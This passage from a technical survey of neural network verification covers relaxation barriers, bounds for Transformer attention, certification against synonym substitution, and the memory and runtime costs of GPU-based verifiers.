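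A second experiment used binary search to find the largest radius each method could certify for ten images per dataset. On the digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest perturbation an attack found that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.5 to 2 for all networks. A stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap.

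Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin's radii on larger networks were within 35% of those from linear programming, and usually within about 10%. Fast methods were therefore close to the barrier before anyone had described it. However, the barrier limits only the verification of a given network, and training can produce networks on which it hardly matters, as the last row of the table shows.

### Ways past the barrier

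One way past the barrier is to relate each ReLU's output to all the inputs of its weighted sum instead of only to the sum, while still handling one ReLU at a time. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small example. Let x and y lie in [0, 1] and let r = ReLU(x − y), so that y + r is the larger of x and y. The triangle for r uses only the range of x − y, which is [−1, 1]. It allows r = 0.5 when x = y = 1, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on y + r. Since x and y are at most 1, r is never more than 1 − y. Adding this constraint gives the exact upper bound of 1.

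*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea into a verifier. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, so the algorithm searches for helpful ones. A fast version of the verifier certified more cases than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

Semidefinite programming can relate neurons in the same layer, but it is much slower and, as Salman and colleagues note, not always tighter, for example when a layer has only one neuron. Multi-neuron constraints, cutting planes, neuron splits and INVPROP's output condition also get past the barrier. The added computation ranges from extra multipliers in each backward pass to a search that may double in size with every split. Shmuel and Katz warn that computing multi-neuron constraints for every neuron may not scale well to larger networks.

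### Limits on approximation

The theorem by Weng and colleagues is broader than the barrier, which concerns only one family of methods. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is 9.2. The proof translates the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain all the items on a list, into a network. Set cover has the same limit on approximation, so the limit carries over to the perturbation problem.

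They also derived a stronger result from the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If it holds, even some algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time cannot give the guarantee. Neither result covers the ℓ∞ ball. Both concern the worst network of each size, so a verifier can still come much closer on trained networks, as Fast-Lin did on small ones.

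### Functions that relaxations can bound exactly

The looseness of a bound depends on the network as well as on the function it computes, as with the two softmax formulas. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that some functions have no network on which interval bounds are exact. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but on [−1, 1] intervals give this network the range [0, 2] instead of [0, 1].

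No other ReLU network for |x| removes the problem entirely. Because the inputs −1 and 1 both give the output 1, the theorem implies that for some interval strictly inside [−1, 1], the output bounds from interval arithmetic still include 1, although |x| is below 1 everywhere in that interval. The same happens whenever a function gives the same output for separate inputs in this way.

The theorem allows networks whose interval bounds are almost exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 result that, for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box in the region. That network may be very large, and training is not guaranteed to find it.

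Baader and colleagues extended the question of exactness to other relaxations. They asked whether, for any continuous function made of linear pieces, some finite ReLU network computes the function and gets exact bounds from the relaxation on every box of inputs. The table gives the answers for functions of one input.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
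|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds with lower slope always 0 or always 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangles | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For some functions of two or more inputs, even convex and increasing ones, no finite ReLU network gets exact bounds on every box from a single-neuron relaxation. One example is the maximum of x and y. Its exact range on a box is easy to find, because its minimum and maximum occur at the lowest and highest corners, but every finite ReLU network that computes it has loose triangle bounds on some box. Bounds can still be exact on a particular box or tight enough for a particular specification, and the limit does not apply once a verifier splits neurons.

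### The limit for multi-neuron relaxations

Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier too. They considered the tightest possible convex relaxation of a whole layer, which no practical tool can compute for a large network. In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The pair (u₁, u₂) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1. A convex relaxation that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. The later layers cannot rule this point out, because each layer is relaxed separately. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

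Relaxing several consecutive layers together removes the error in this network, but not in general. One can add layers between the network's two halves that only copy their inputs, until no group of jointly relaxed layers reaches from one half to the other. This is possible even if each group covers a fixed share of the layers, as long as that share is below 100%. Relaxing the entire network together would be exact, but is as hard as verification. The theorem therefore implies that every convex relaxation covering less than the entire network fails badly on some network. It doesn't show that trained networks resemble the constructed ones.

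Mao, Zhang and Vechev also show that for any ReLU network and any convex region bounded by linear constraints, an equivalent network exists on which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Their construction appends a few ReLUs that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so one has to know those values first. Their contrast with what is impossible for single-neuron relaxations is uneven, because the clipping would make even plain intervals exact for that one region, while Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. The example with the maximum of x and y is better evidence of a real difference, because bounding ReLU(x − y) jointly with x and y is exact on every box.

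They also prove that branch and bound never needs more cases with the tightest layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation. The proof assumes that the single-neuron verifier keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, whereas real verifiers stop as soon as a bound proves the specification. It also doesn't account for how long each case takes. They state that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but MN-BaB uses multi-neuron ones.

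### When a bound is useless

A sound lower bound on a margin proves robustness only if its error is smaller than the true minimum margin. In the example network at ε = 0.2, the specification "f > 4" holds with a minimum margin of 0.6. The interval bound has an error of 3.6 and the linear bound an error of 1.63, so neither proves the specification.

The true minimum is normally unknown, but an attack gives an upper limit on it. If the lowest margin an attack finds is 0.5 and the proved bound is −0.1, the bound is at most 0.6 below the true minimum, and better slopes or a few splits may be enough to decide whether the property holds. If the bound is −20, the verifier has to raise it by more than 20 to prove the property.

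A bound is also useless if it is no better than one that holds for every input. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a lower bound of −3 on their difference contains no information. Raw scores have no such limits, but for an image classifier one can bound the margin over all possible images, letting every pixel range from 0 to 1. If the bound for the small ball is hardly better than this one, the verifier has lost nearly all the information that the image is close to x₀. The average margin bound of −246,000 that forward linear bounds gave on an interval-trained network would almost certainly fail this test.

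The linear programme can help to decide what to try next. If its bound proves the specification when computed with the tightest intermediate bounds, better slopes and intermediate bounds may be enough. If it does not, optimising the slopes will not help, and the remaining options are splits, cuts or multi-neuron constraints, a smaller ε, or retraining the network. Solving the linear programme exactly is too slow for large networks, but a well-optimised α-CROWN bound that has stopped improving is a reasonable substitute.

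## Transformers and language models

A Transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. In the networks discussed so far, most of the looseness in the bounds comes from activation functions. A Transformer has activation functions too, but its attention layers also multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input.

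### One attention layer, step by step

An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. It multiplies every embedding xᵢ by three weight matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then computes

score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
weight: pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)
output: yᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ,

where d is the number of entries in a query. Most Transformers run several such "heads" side by side. The queries, keys and values are weighted sums, so linear bounds pass through them without loss. Each of the three formulas loses precision.

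An attention score is a sum of d products, and the verifier bounds each product with a McCormick plane. Suppose a token's embedding, query and key all equal x, where x lies in [−1, 1]. The token's attention score with itself is x², which lies in [0, 1]. The McCormick rule treats the two factors as separate variables and gives the lower planes −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Each plane falls to −3 at one end of the interval, which is a looser lower bound than the −1 from interval arithmetic. Averaging the two planes gives the constant −1, the same as the interval bound.

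The errors add up over the d products. In a head with d = 64, if every query and key entry has an interval of width 0.2, each plane can be wrong by up to 0.04 and the score can be wrong by up to 64 × 0.04/8 = 0.32. If the widths are 1, the score can be wrong by up to 8.

The softmax then exponentiates the scores, and an error of 8 in a score changes its exponential by a factor of almost 3,000. Suppose the token in the example can attend only to itself and to one other token, whose score is fixed at 0. Its true weight on itself is between 0.5 and 0.73, but a lower bound of −3 on the score would allow a weight of 0.05, even with an exact softmax. Composing the softmax from elementary operations adds the errors described earlier.

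In the last step, the output is an average of the values, since the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately drops this constraint. Suppose two tokens have values in [9, 11] and weights that each lie in [0.12, 0.88]. The output must lie in [9, 11], but interval arithmetic gives about [2.1, 19.4]. Linear bounds are tighter because they can express that one weight rises as the other falls, but the values still multiply any error in the weights by about 10.

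Most Transformers also normalise each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which adds another division by an uncertain quantity. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed this division from their networks in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which presented what they describe as the first verifier for this architecture. They report tighter bounds and similar accuracy without it. Xu and colleagues made the same change in their text classifier, so both sets of certificates apply to slightly simplified Transformers.

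### How one token reaches every output

If only token r can change, the first-layer score sᵢⱼ is a product of two uncertain quantities only when i and j are both r. Every other score is constant or linear in xᵣ. But the attention weight on token r is never zero, so every output of the layer depends on xᵣ. From the second layer on, all the queries and keys are uncertain. With 32 tokens, the number of scores per head that need a product relaxation rises from 1 in the first layer to 1,024 in each later layer.

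This dependence also makes a backward pass slow, because the pass needs coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues therefore carry linear bounds forward through the attention layers, as functions of the perturbed embeddings only, and use backward passes for the other operations. With n tokens, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices by a factor proportional to n. On a small classifier for Yelp reviews, the combined method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Backward passes alone certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and forward propagation alone certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

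### Balls around word embeddings

Text is discrete, but embeddings are lists of real numbers, so a verifier can use the same kind of ball around an embedding as around an image. It lets one word's embedding move by up to ε, keeps the other words fixed, and tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same.

Shi and colleagues did this for Transformers that classify text as positive or negative. The networks had one to three layers and four attention heads, and represented each token with 256 numbers. The table shows the average radius, in Euclidean distance, for ten test sentences of at most 32 tokens. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the network's answer.

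| Data and layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer makes the interval radius 300 to 1,400 times smaller. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much less, but on Yelp it still falls almost sevenfold from one layer to three, while the last column hardly changes. Looser bounds probably explain most of this decline. The true radius may be smaller than the last column suggests, because the ball also contains points that are not words, and some might change the answer. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered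 too hard to verify tightly.

The certified radii also indicate which words the network relies on, since a small radius suggests that the network is sensitive to that word. On 100 SST sentences, the words ranked least important by radius were an average of 0.01 from neutral on a scale that runs to 2, compared with 0.40 for the words ranked least important by gradient.

In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced a different verifier, DeepT. It uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables, so errors that depend on the same variable can cancel. They extended zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls and reported average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the previous best method.

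Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, returned to the products in the attention scores. The 2020 method always uses the same one of the two McCormick planes. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes for a product, the tighter bound at each point is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing this ReLU with a lower line of slope α gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, the adjustable average of the two planes mentioned earlier. One version of the method uses CROWN's slope rule, which picks one of the two planes. The other version optimises all the averaging weights by gradient methods, as α-CROWN does with slopes.

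Liu and colleagues tested both versions on networks with up to six layers and 512 numbers per token, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model based on BERT. They allowed one word to vary within an ℓ1 ball. With a single layer, the new planes made little difference. With six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the 2020 method's, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times as large.

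On the six-layer SST network, the optimisation took an average of 974 seconds to find the largest certified radius, compared with 11 for the 2020 method. Liu and colleagues argue that their method should scale to more complex models because it is slower than the 2020 method by a roughly constant factor at every depth, but the 2020 method itself took 190 times as long on six layers as on one.

The comparison also leaves out DeepT, so it does not show that the new bounds are the tightest available. In a smaller test on a three-layer network with a fixed radius, optimising the planes raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of only 0.46%. A tighter softmax relaxation from *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) raised it by 1.18%, and combining the two raised it by 1.61%.

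### Replacing words with synonyms

A ball around an embedding is a poor model of what an attacker can do with words. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the ball may contain few words that make sense in the sentence. A more direct specification lists the allowed replacements for each word and lets the attacker replace at most δ words.

Xu and colleagues used lists of replacement words that a program had built. For each word, the program took the eight nearest words in an embedding space that places synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It then removed any replacement that made the sentence much less probable according to a language model.

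The linear bound on the margin has the form b + Σ wₜ · e(word t), where e(word t) is the embedding of the word in position t and wₜ contains its coefficients. Concretization has to minimise this over all allowed sentences. With 32 words, eight synonyms for each and δ = 6, there are about 240 billion of them. Dynamic programming finds the minimum without listing them. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of b plus the first i terms when the attacker has replaced j of the first i words. Starting from g(0, 0) = b, each new word either stays or changes:

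g(i, j) = the smaller of
g(i − 1, j) + wᵢ · e(original word i) and
g(i − 1, j − 1) + the lowest wᵢ · e(synonym of word i).

If j is 0, only the first option exists, and if j equals i, only the second. After the last word, n, the bound is the lowest g(n, j) over all j ≤ δ.

For example, suppose b = −0.5 and the three words in "truly great film" contribute 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 as written, and −0.1, 0.4 and 0 when replaced by their most damaging synonyms. The table shows g after each word.

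| After | No replacement | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly" | −0.3 | −0.6 | – | – |
| "great" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | – |
| "film" | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The bound proves that no single replacement changes the answer, but it cannot prove this for two replacements. Because each word contributes a separate term, the verifier could also sort the possible reductions (0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) and subtract the δ largest, which gives the same result.

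Interval bound propagation has no linear function to minimise in this way, so in these experiments its bounds had to cover every word changing at once, whatever the value of δ.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues applied the method to SST-2, the two-class version of SST. They used a one-layer Transformer with four heads and a one-layer bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time. Both had a hidden size of 64 and read at most 32 tokens. The table shows the percentage of test sentences that each network classified correctly and, for δ = 1 and δ = 6, the percentage also proved robust. For ordinary training, the table gives the best result of the three verification methods tested. The certified networks were trained for δ = 6.

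| Network | Training | Unaltered text | δ = 1 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Ordinary | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | Intervals | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM | Intervals with a backward pass | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer | Intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | Intervals with a backward pass | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

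Linear bounds were needed on the ordinarily trained Transformer, where intervals alone certified only 0.6%. On the ordinarily trained LSTM, linear bounds certified nothing. One likely reason is that an LSTM processes 32 words in 32 successive steps, each multiplying uncertain quantities, whereas this Transformer has a single layer.

Certified training reduced ordinary accuracy by only four to six points and raised verified accuracy to about 77% for both networks. The results hardly depend on δ because the last training epochs used interval bounds alone, which prepared the networks for changes to every word. When Xu and colleagues instead trained the Transformer on linear bounds throughout, allowing for one replacement, its verified accuracy fell from 77.0% at δ = 1 to 73.9% at δ = 6. The backward pass slightly improved training for the Transformer, but the LSTM's gain of 0.4 points is well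 within the variation between runs.

DeepT later certified longer texts in which every word could be swapped for any of its synonyms. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts for which checking each resulting sentence individually would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

### Vision Transformers

A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches eight pixels wide, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 16 tokens. When every pixel can change, every token is uncertain, so even the first layer needs a product relaxation for every score.

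Even on vision Transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, verifiers leave many specifications undecided. As reported earlier, GenBaB's splitting proved 59% of the specifications for one such network, and α,β-CROWN left unsolved 75 of the 200 vision Transformer instances in the 2025 competition. At least four of the seven competing tools did not enter this benchmark, according to the tool descriptions collected by Kaulen and colleagues.

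### The distance to current language models

The six-layer classifier of Liu and colleagues is the largest attention network above with deterministic bounds from 2025 or 2026. The table compares it with earlier networks and with Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025. The parameter counts for the two text classifiers are estimates based on their layer widths and exclude word embeddings.

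| Network | Parameters | Input | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer classifier of Shi and colleagues | 1.6 million | Up to 32 tokens | One or two word embeddings |
| Vision Transformers in the competition | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 pixel values | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 |
| Six-layer classifier of Liu and colleagues | 9.4 million | A sentence or review | One word embedding |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | Up to 128,000 tokens | Anything a user types |

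Kimi K2 has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the six-layer classifier, although it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Its longest input has 4,000 times as many tokens as the 32-token sentences, so it has 16 million times as many pairs of tokens.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that earlier Transformer verifiers handle only substitutions, whereas real changes to a text include insertions, deletions and swaps. Inserting one word shifts every later word, so it can change the network's input at all of those positions. The only earlier method for arbitrary combinations of such changes, ARC, works on recurrent networks such as LSTMs.

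All the text classifiers above process a text once and assign it to one of two classes. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If an allowed change to the prompt can alter the first token, a proof about the whole answer has to cover each possible continuation separately. Two possible choices at each of ten tokens produce 1,024 continuations.

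### Specifications for harmful or untrue text

Tighter bounds alone would not be enough to certify that a language model never produces harmful or false text. A verifier also needs a mathematically defined set of inputs and a condition it can compute from the output. For the sentiment classifiers, a list of synonyms defines the inputs, and the condition is a positive margin.

Some narrow statements about language models also fit this form. For example, one could require that, after a particular question, the token "No" scores higher than "Yes" for every allowed choice of synonyms. The difference between the two scores is an ordinary margin, so the only obstacles to certifying it are loose bounds and the amount of computation.

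No comparable formula exists for harm, because the same facts about a toxic chemical can protect a laboratory worker or help a poisoner, depending on who asks and why. Truth depends on the world outside the network, so a sentence that names a country's president can become false after an election even though the model and its output stay the same.

One workaround is to train a second network to rate how harmful a text is, and to require a low rating. The certificate would then apply only to the rating. If the second network gives a dangerous answer a low rating, even a verifier with perfectly tight bounds would certify that answer.

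The set of inputs to certify is just as hard to specify. A certificate for a list of synonym substitutions does not cover paraphrases, translations or long conversations that lead to the same request.

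## Memory and running time

A verifier can fail even when its linear bounds are tight enough to prove a specification, because the computation may not fit in a graphics card's memory or finish within the time limit. Either can happen with a network that classifies an ordinary image in milliseconds.

### What fills the memory

In a network for images of 32 by 32 pixels, a convolutional layer with 100 channels (grids of neurons that share weights) has about 100,000 neurons. With filters three pixels wide, there are 90,000 weights between two such layers, which take 0.36 MB in 32-bit arithmetic. But to bound every neuron of one layer in terms of an earlier layer, the verifier needs a coefficient for each pair of neurons. Stored as a dense matrix, these 10 billion coefficients take 40 GB. A second matrix for the upper bounds brings the total to 80 GB, the entire memory of the card that LeCates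 and Wu used. According to Lyu and colleagues, CROWN's memory use grows with the largest product of two layer widths, so doubling every width quadruples it.

Running time grows even faster than memory use. Propagating a dense matrix of this size back through one fully connected layer takes 10¹⁵ multiplications, or 100 seconds at 10 trillion per second. Bounding all the neurons in ten such layers requires 36 of these matrix products, so the lower bounds alone take an hour. If α-CROWN also optimises the intermediate bounds, it repeats this work at every optimisation step.

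Slopes take up memory too. Suppose two layers each have 10,000 unstable neurons, and each one in the second layer has its own slope for each one in the first. That makes 100 million slopes, or 400 MB. The optimiser also needs a gradient and two running averages for each slope, and auto_LiRPA by default saves a copy of the best slopes found so far. The total is then about 2 GB.

Li and colleagues report that a graphics card can process tens of thousands of cases at once during branch and bound, but that the memory for each case's bounds, slopes and multipliers adds up in proportion to the number of cases in the batch.

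### Savings that leave the bounds unchanged

Most entries of a convolutional network's coefficient matrix are zero, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the layer before. *GPUPoly*, a verifier that Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, presented at a 2021 conference, stores only the coefficients inside this patch. If the patch in one layer is W neurons wide, the patch in the layer before has width

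(W − 1) × stride + filter width,

where the stride is the distance the filter moves between neighbouring neurons. With filters of width 3 and stride 1, the patch is 3 neurons wide after one layer and 11 after five. In the example with 100 channels, the matrix needs about 0.37 GB after one layer and 5 GB after five. After 16 layers the patch is wider than the image, and the saving has disappeared.

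A sparse format that stores a position next to every coefficient is poorly suited to graphics cards. GPUPoly packs each patch into a small dense block that the card can multiply efficiently. Müller and colleagues argued that verifiers written in PyTorch could not use this structure and ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. However, auto_LiRPA gained a memory-efficient method for convolutional layers in October 2020, according to the library's project page.

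Like Luna, GPUPoly starts backward passes only for the neurons that are still unstable under interval bounds. If 1% of the neurons are unstable, the 40 GB matrix shrinks to 0.4 GB. During the backward pass, GPUPoly keeps recomputing the bounds and drops the row of any neuron that turns out to be stable. If the remaining rows still do not fit, it processes them in groups, which takes longer but gives the same bounds.

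Luna creates the slopes for unstable neurons only when a backward pass first reaches their layer.

### What GPUPoly could verify

Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. They compared it with CROWN-IBP, which computes its intermediate bounds using interval arithmetic. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method proved robust.

| Data and network | Neurons | Training | ε | Images | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly | GPUPoly: median time |
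|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 88,000 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | Certified, with CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 | 3.83 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | Certified, with DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | Certified, with DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

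On the study's three ordinarily trained networks, CROWN-IBP proved no specifications and GPUPoly proved 20,695. The gap was small on three of the four networks trained with CROWN-IBP, but on the fourth, a digit classifier, CROWN-IBP proved 4,071 specifications and GPUPoly proved 7,122. Certified training therefore reduces the number of proofs lost by using intermediate bounds that take less computation, but that number is not always small.

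The best-known result is a median of 34.5 milliseconds for a network with almost a million neurons. Training had left few of this network's neurons unstable, and a small number of images took orders of magnitude longer. Running time depends heavily on how many neurons training leaves unstable. In the two ResNet18 rows, the adversarially trained network took over 23,000 times as long as the certified one, although its radius was about 16 times smaller.

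GPUPoly was up to 68,000 times as fast as DeepPoly running on a 14-core processor, and its bounds were equally tight. Müller and colleagues report a speedup of up to 250 times on ordinarily trained networks, but their median times imply 900 to 1,900. GPUPoly achieved these speedups even though it guards against rounding errors by storing an interval for each coefficient, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

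### Savings that loosen the bounds

A verifier can also stop each backward pass after a few layers and substitute linear bounds it has already computed for the earlier layers. Lyu and colleagues call this Relaxed-CROWN. This shortens the passes, but terms from the skipped layers can no longer cancel. If each pass goes back only one layer, the method is the same as forward mode, which gave −56 on the example network, compared with −42 for the full pass.

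Forward mode's lower and upper coefficients take 2.5 GB for 100,000 neurons and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. They also limit parallelism, as *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) describes. Each group of threads on a graphics card shares a small, fast memory, so fewer threads can run together when the coefficients take up more of it.

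Neurons can also share slopes. Wang and colleagues use one set of slopes and multipliers for all bounds that start in the same layer. In the earlier example with five layers of 1,000 neurons, this reduces the number of slopes from 10 million to 10,000. auto_LiRPA offers the same option for very large models, and its documentation describes the bounds as "slightly looser". By default, the library also leaves the intermediate bounds fixed and optimises only those of the last layer. With interval bounds, this gave −40.69 instead of −36.75 on the example network.

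Using a slow method only where a faster one has failed avoids this loss. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, do this separately for each wrong class. Their procedure, CORE, tries the fastest verifier first and moves to a slower one only if the margin is still unproved. On a fully connected digit-classification network, it certified as many images as semidefinite programming and reduced the average time by up to 86.3%.

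### Dividing a network between two GPUs

The capacity of a single graphics card limits all of these methods. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from training large models so that auto_LiRPA could use several cards.

Tensor parallelism divides the calculation between GPUs. For a pair of consecutive layers, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin call a sharded zone, each GPU stores the weights of half the neurons in the first layer and computes only those neurons. It then computes their contribution to the second layer, and the GPUs add their results together. This divides the coefficient matrices between the GPUs as well as the weights.

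Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides only the storage of the weights. With two GPUs, each keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the complete matrix, and afterwards each deletes the half it received. Every GPU still does the full calculation, so this saves memory but no time.

Their memory model assumes d layers of width h, P GPUs, and C coefficient matrices in memory at once:

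| Method | Peak memory, in multiples of h² |
|---|---|
| One GPU | d + C |
| Tensor parallelism | (d + C)/P |
| Sharded weights | d/P + 1 + C |

The extra 1 in the last row is the complete weight matrix that each GPU assembles temporarily.

Tensor parallelism nearly halved peak memory per GPU, from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two. The test used a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and bounded 2,048 input regions at once.

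This saving can make the bounds much looser. To match CROWN exactly, the GPUs would have to exchange data throughout every intermediate backward pass, so the implementation uses interval bounds for the neurons inside a sharded zone. The table shows how much the output bounds changed on three digit classifiers at ε = 0.02.

| Network | Sharded zones | Change in lower bound | Change in upper bound |
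|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 256 × 4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256 × 6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

All the bounds remained sound, but a bound that is 792 too low is almost certainly useless for a digit classifier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the agreement in the first row to the absence of a ReLU in the zone. A more likely reason is that the zone's ReLU follows the network's first weighted sum, where interval bounds are exact.

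### Sharded weights

FSDP gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU in all eight tests, because it changes only where the weights are stored. It saved almost no memory for layers of up to 1,024 neurons. The table shows memory use in MB for wider networks, before and during the calculation of CROWN bounds.

| Width and layers | One GPU: before | Sharded: before | One GPU: peak | Sharded: peak | Peak saving |
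|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4 | 2,272 | 417 | 3,800 | 2,527 | 34% |
| 8,192 × 4 | 8,760 | 1,594 | 14,759 | 9,782 | 34% |
| 4,096 × 8 | 9,721 | 930 | 16,726 | 10,232 | 39% |

These savings are larger than the memory model predicts. For four layers and two GPUs, it predicts about 12% to 20%, depending on C, and its prediction could not exceed 25% even if the coefficient matrices took no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to other buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates on one GPU and that their version partly avoids.

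These buffers seem to account for most of the saving. Four layers of 8,192 neurons have at most about 1.1 GB of weights, so splitting the weights between two GPUs can save only about half a gigabyte, but peak memory use fell by 5 GB. A better single-GPU implementation might therefore save much of the same memory.

### The bottleneck during branch and bound

In complete verification, sharding the weights across two GPUs did not reduce peak memory per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch and bound on the 256 × 6 digit network, whose weights take about 1.5 MB. With 4,096 cases per batch, peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each GPU when the weights were split across two. They report that the slopes took up about 1.5 GB and were the bottleneck.

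The measurements support at least part of this conclusion. With 512 cases per batch, the single-GPU peak was only 212 MB, so each additional case needed about 0.37 MB. Weights cannot cause this growth, because all the cases share them. But coefficient matrices and the data needed for gradients also grow with the batch, and 1.5 GB is nearly the whole peak, so that figure probably includes some of these as well as the slopes.

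FSDP showed no advantage over a single GPU when Vorobyov and Ilyushin gave both the same work. An early comparison had suggested a "27×" advantage, but the two versions had processed different numbers of cases. The study does not specify whether the 27× figure refers to memory or time.

They also extended FSDP to convolutional layers and tested it on two residual networks that sort images into 100 classes. Peak memory fell from 960 to 930 MB on the medium network but rose from 4,611 to 4,642 MB on the large one, where exchanging weights took more memory than sharding saved. With and without sharding, α-CROWN proved the large network's specification without any branching. Sharding therefore works with a convolutional competition network, but one GPU was already enough for this proof. A small vision Transformer also gave identical results with and without sharding, and its peak memory was 1,020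 MB although its weights took up only 0.3 MB.

All the experiments used two GPUs and a few networks, so they don't show how either technique scales. In the memory model, each GPU added under FSDP saves less memory than the one before. With four layers and four coefficient matrices, FSDP saves 12.5% on two GPUs and at most 37.5% on any number. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes among the GPUs next. Giving each GPU different cases would also do this, without loosening the bounds, and would save time.

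### What more hardware can change

More memory allows wider layers and larger batches, and faster GPUs let a verifier use full backward passes where it would otherwise rely on intervals. But these gains shrink as networks grow. Even if 16 GPUs divided every dense matrix perfectly, they could handle layers only four times as wide as one GPU can. Each matrix product would then take four times as long, because the 16 GPUs would share 64 times as many multiplications. In branch and bound, doubling the speed may allow only one more split per branch.

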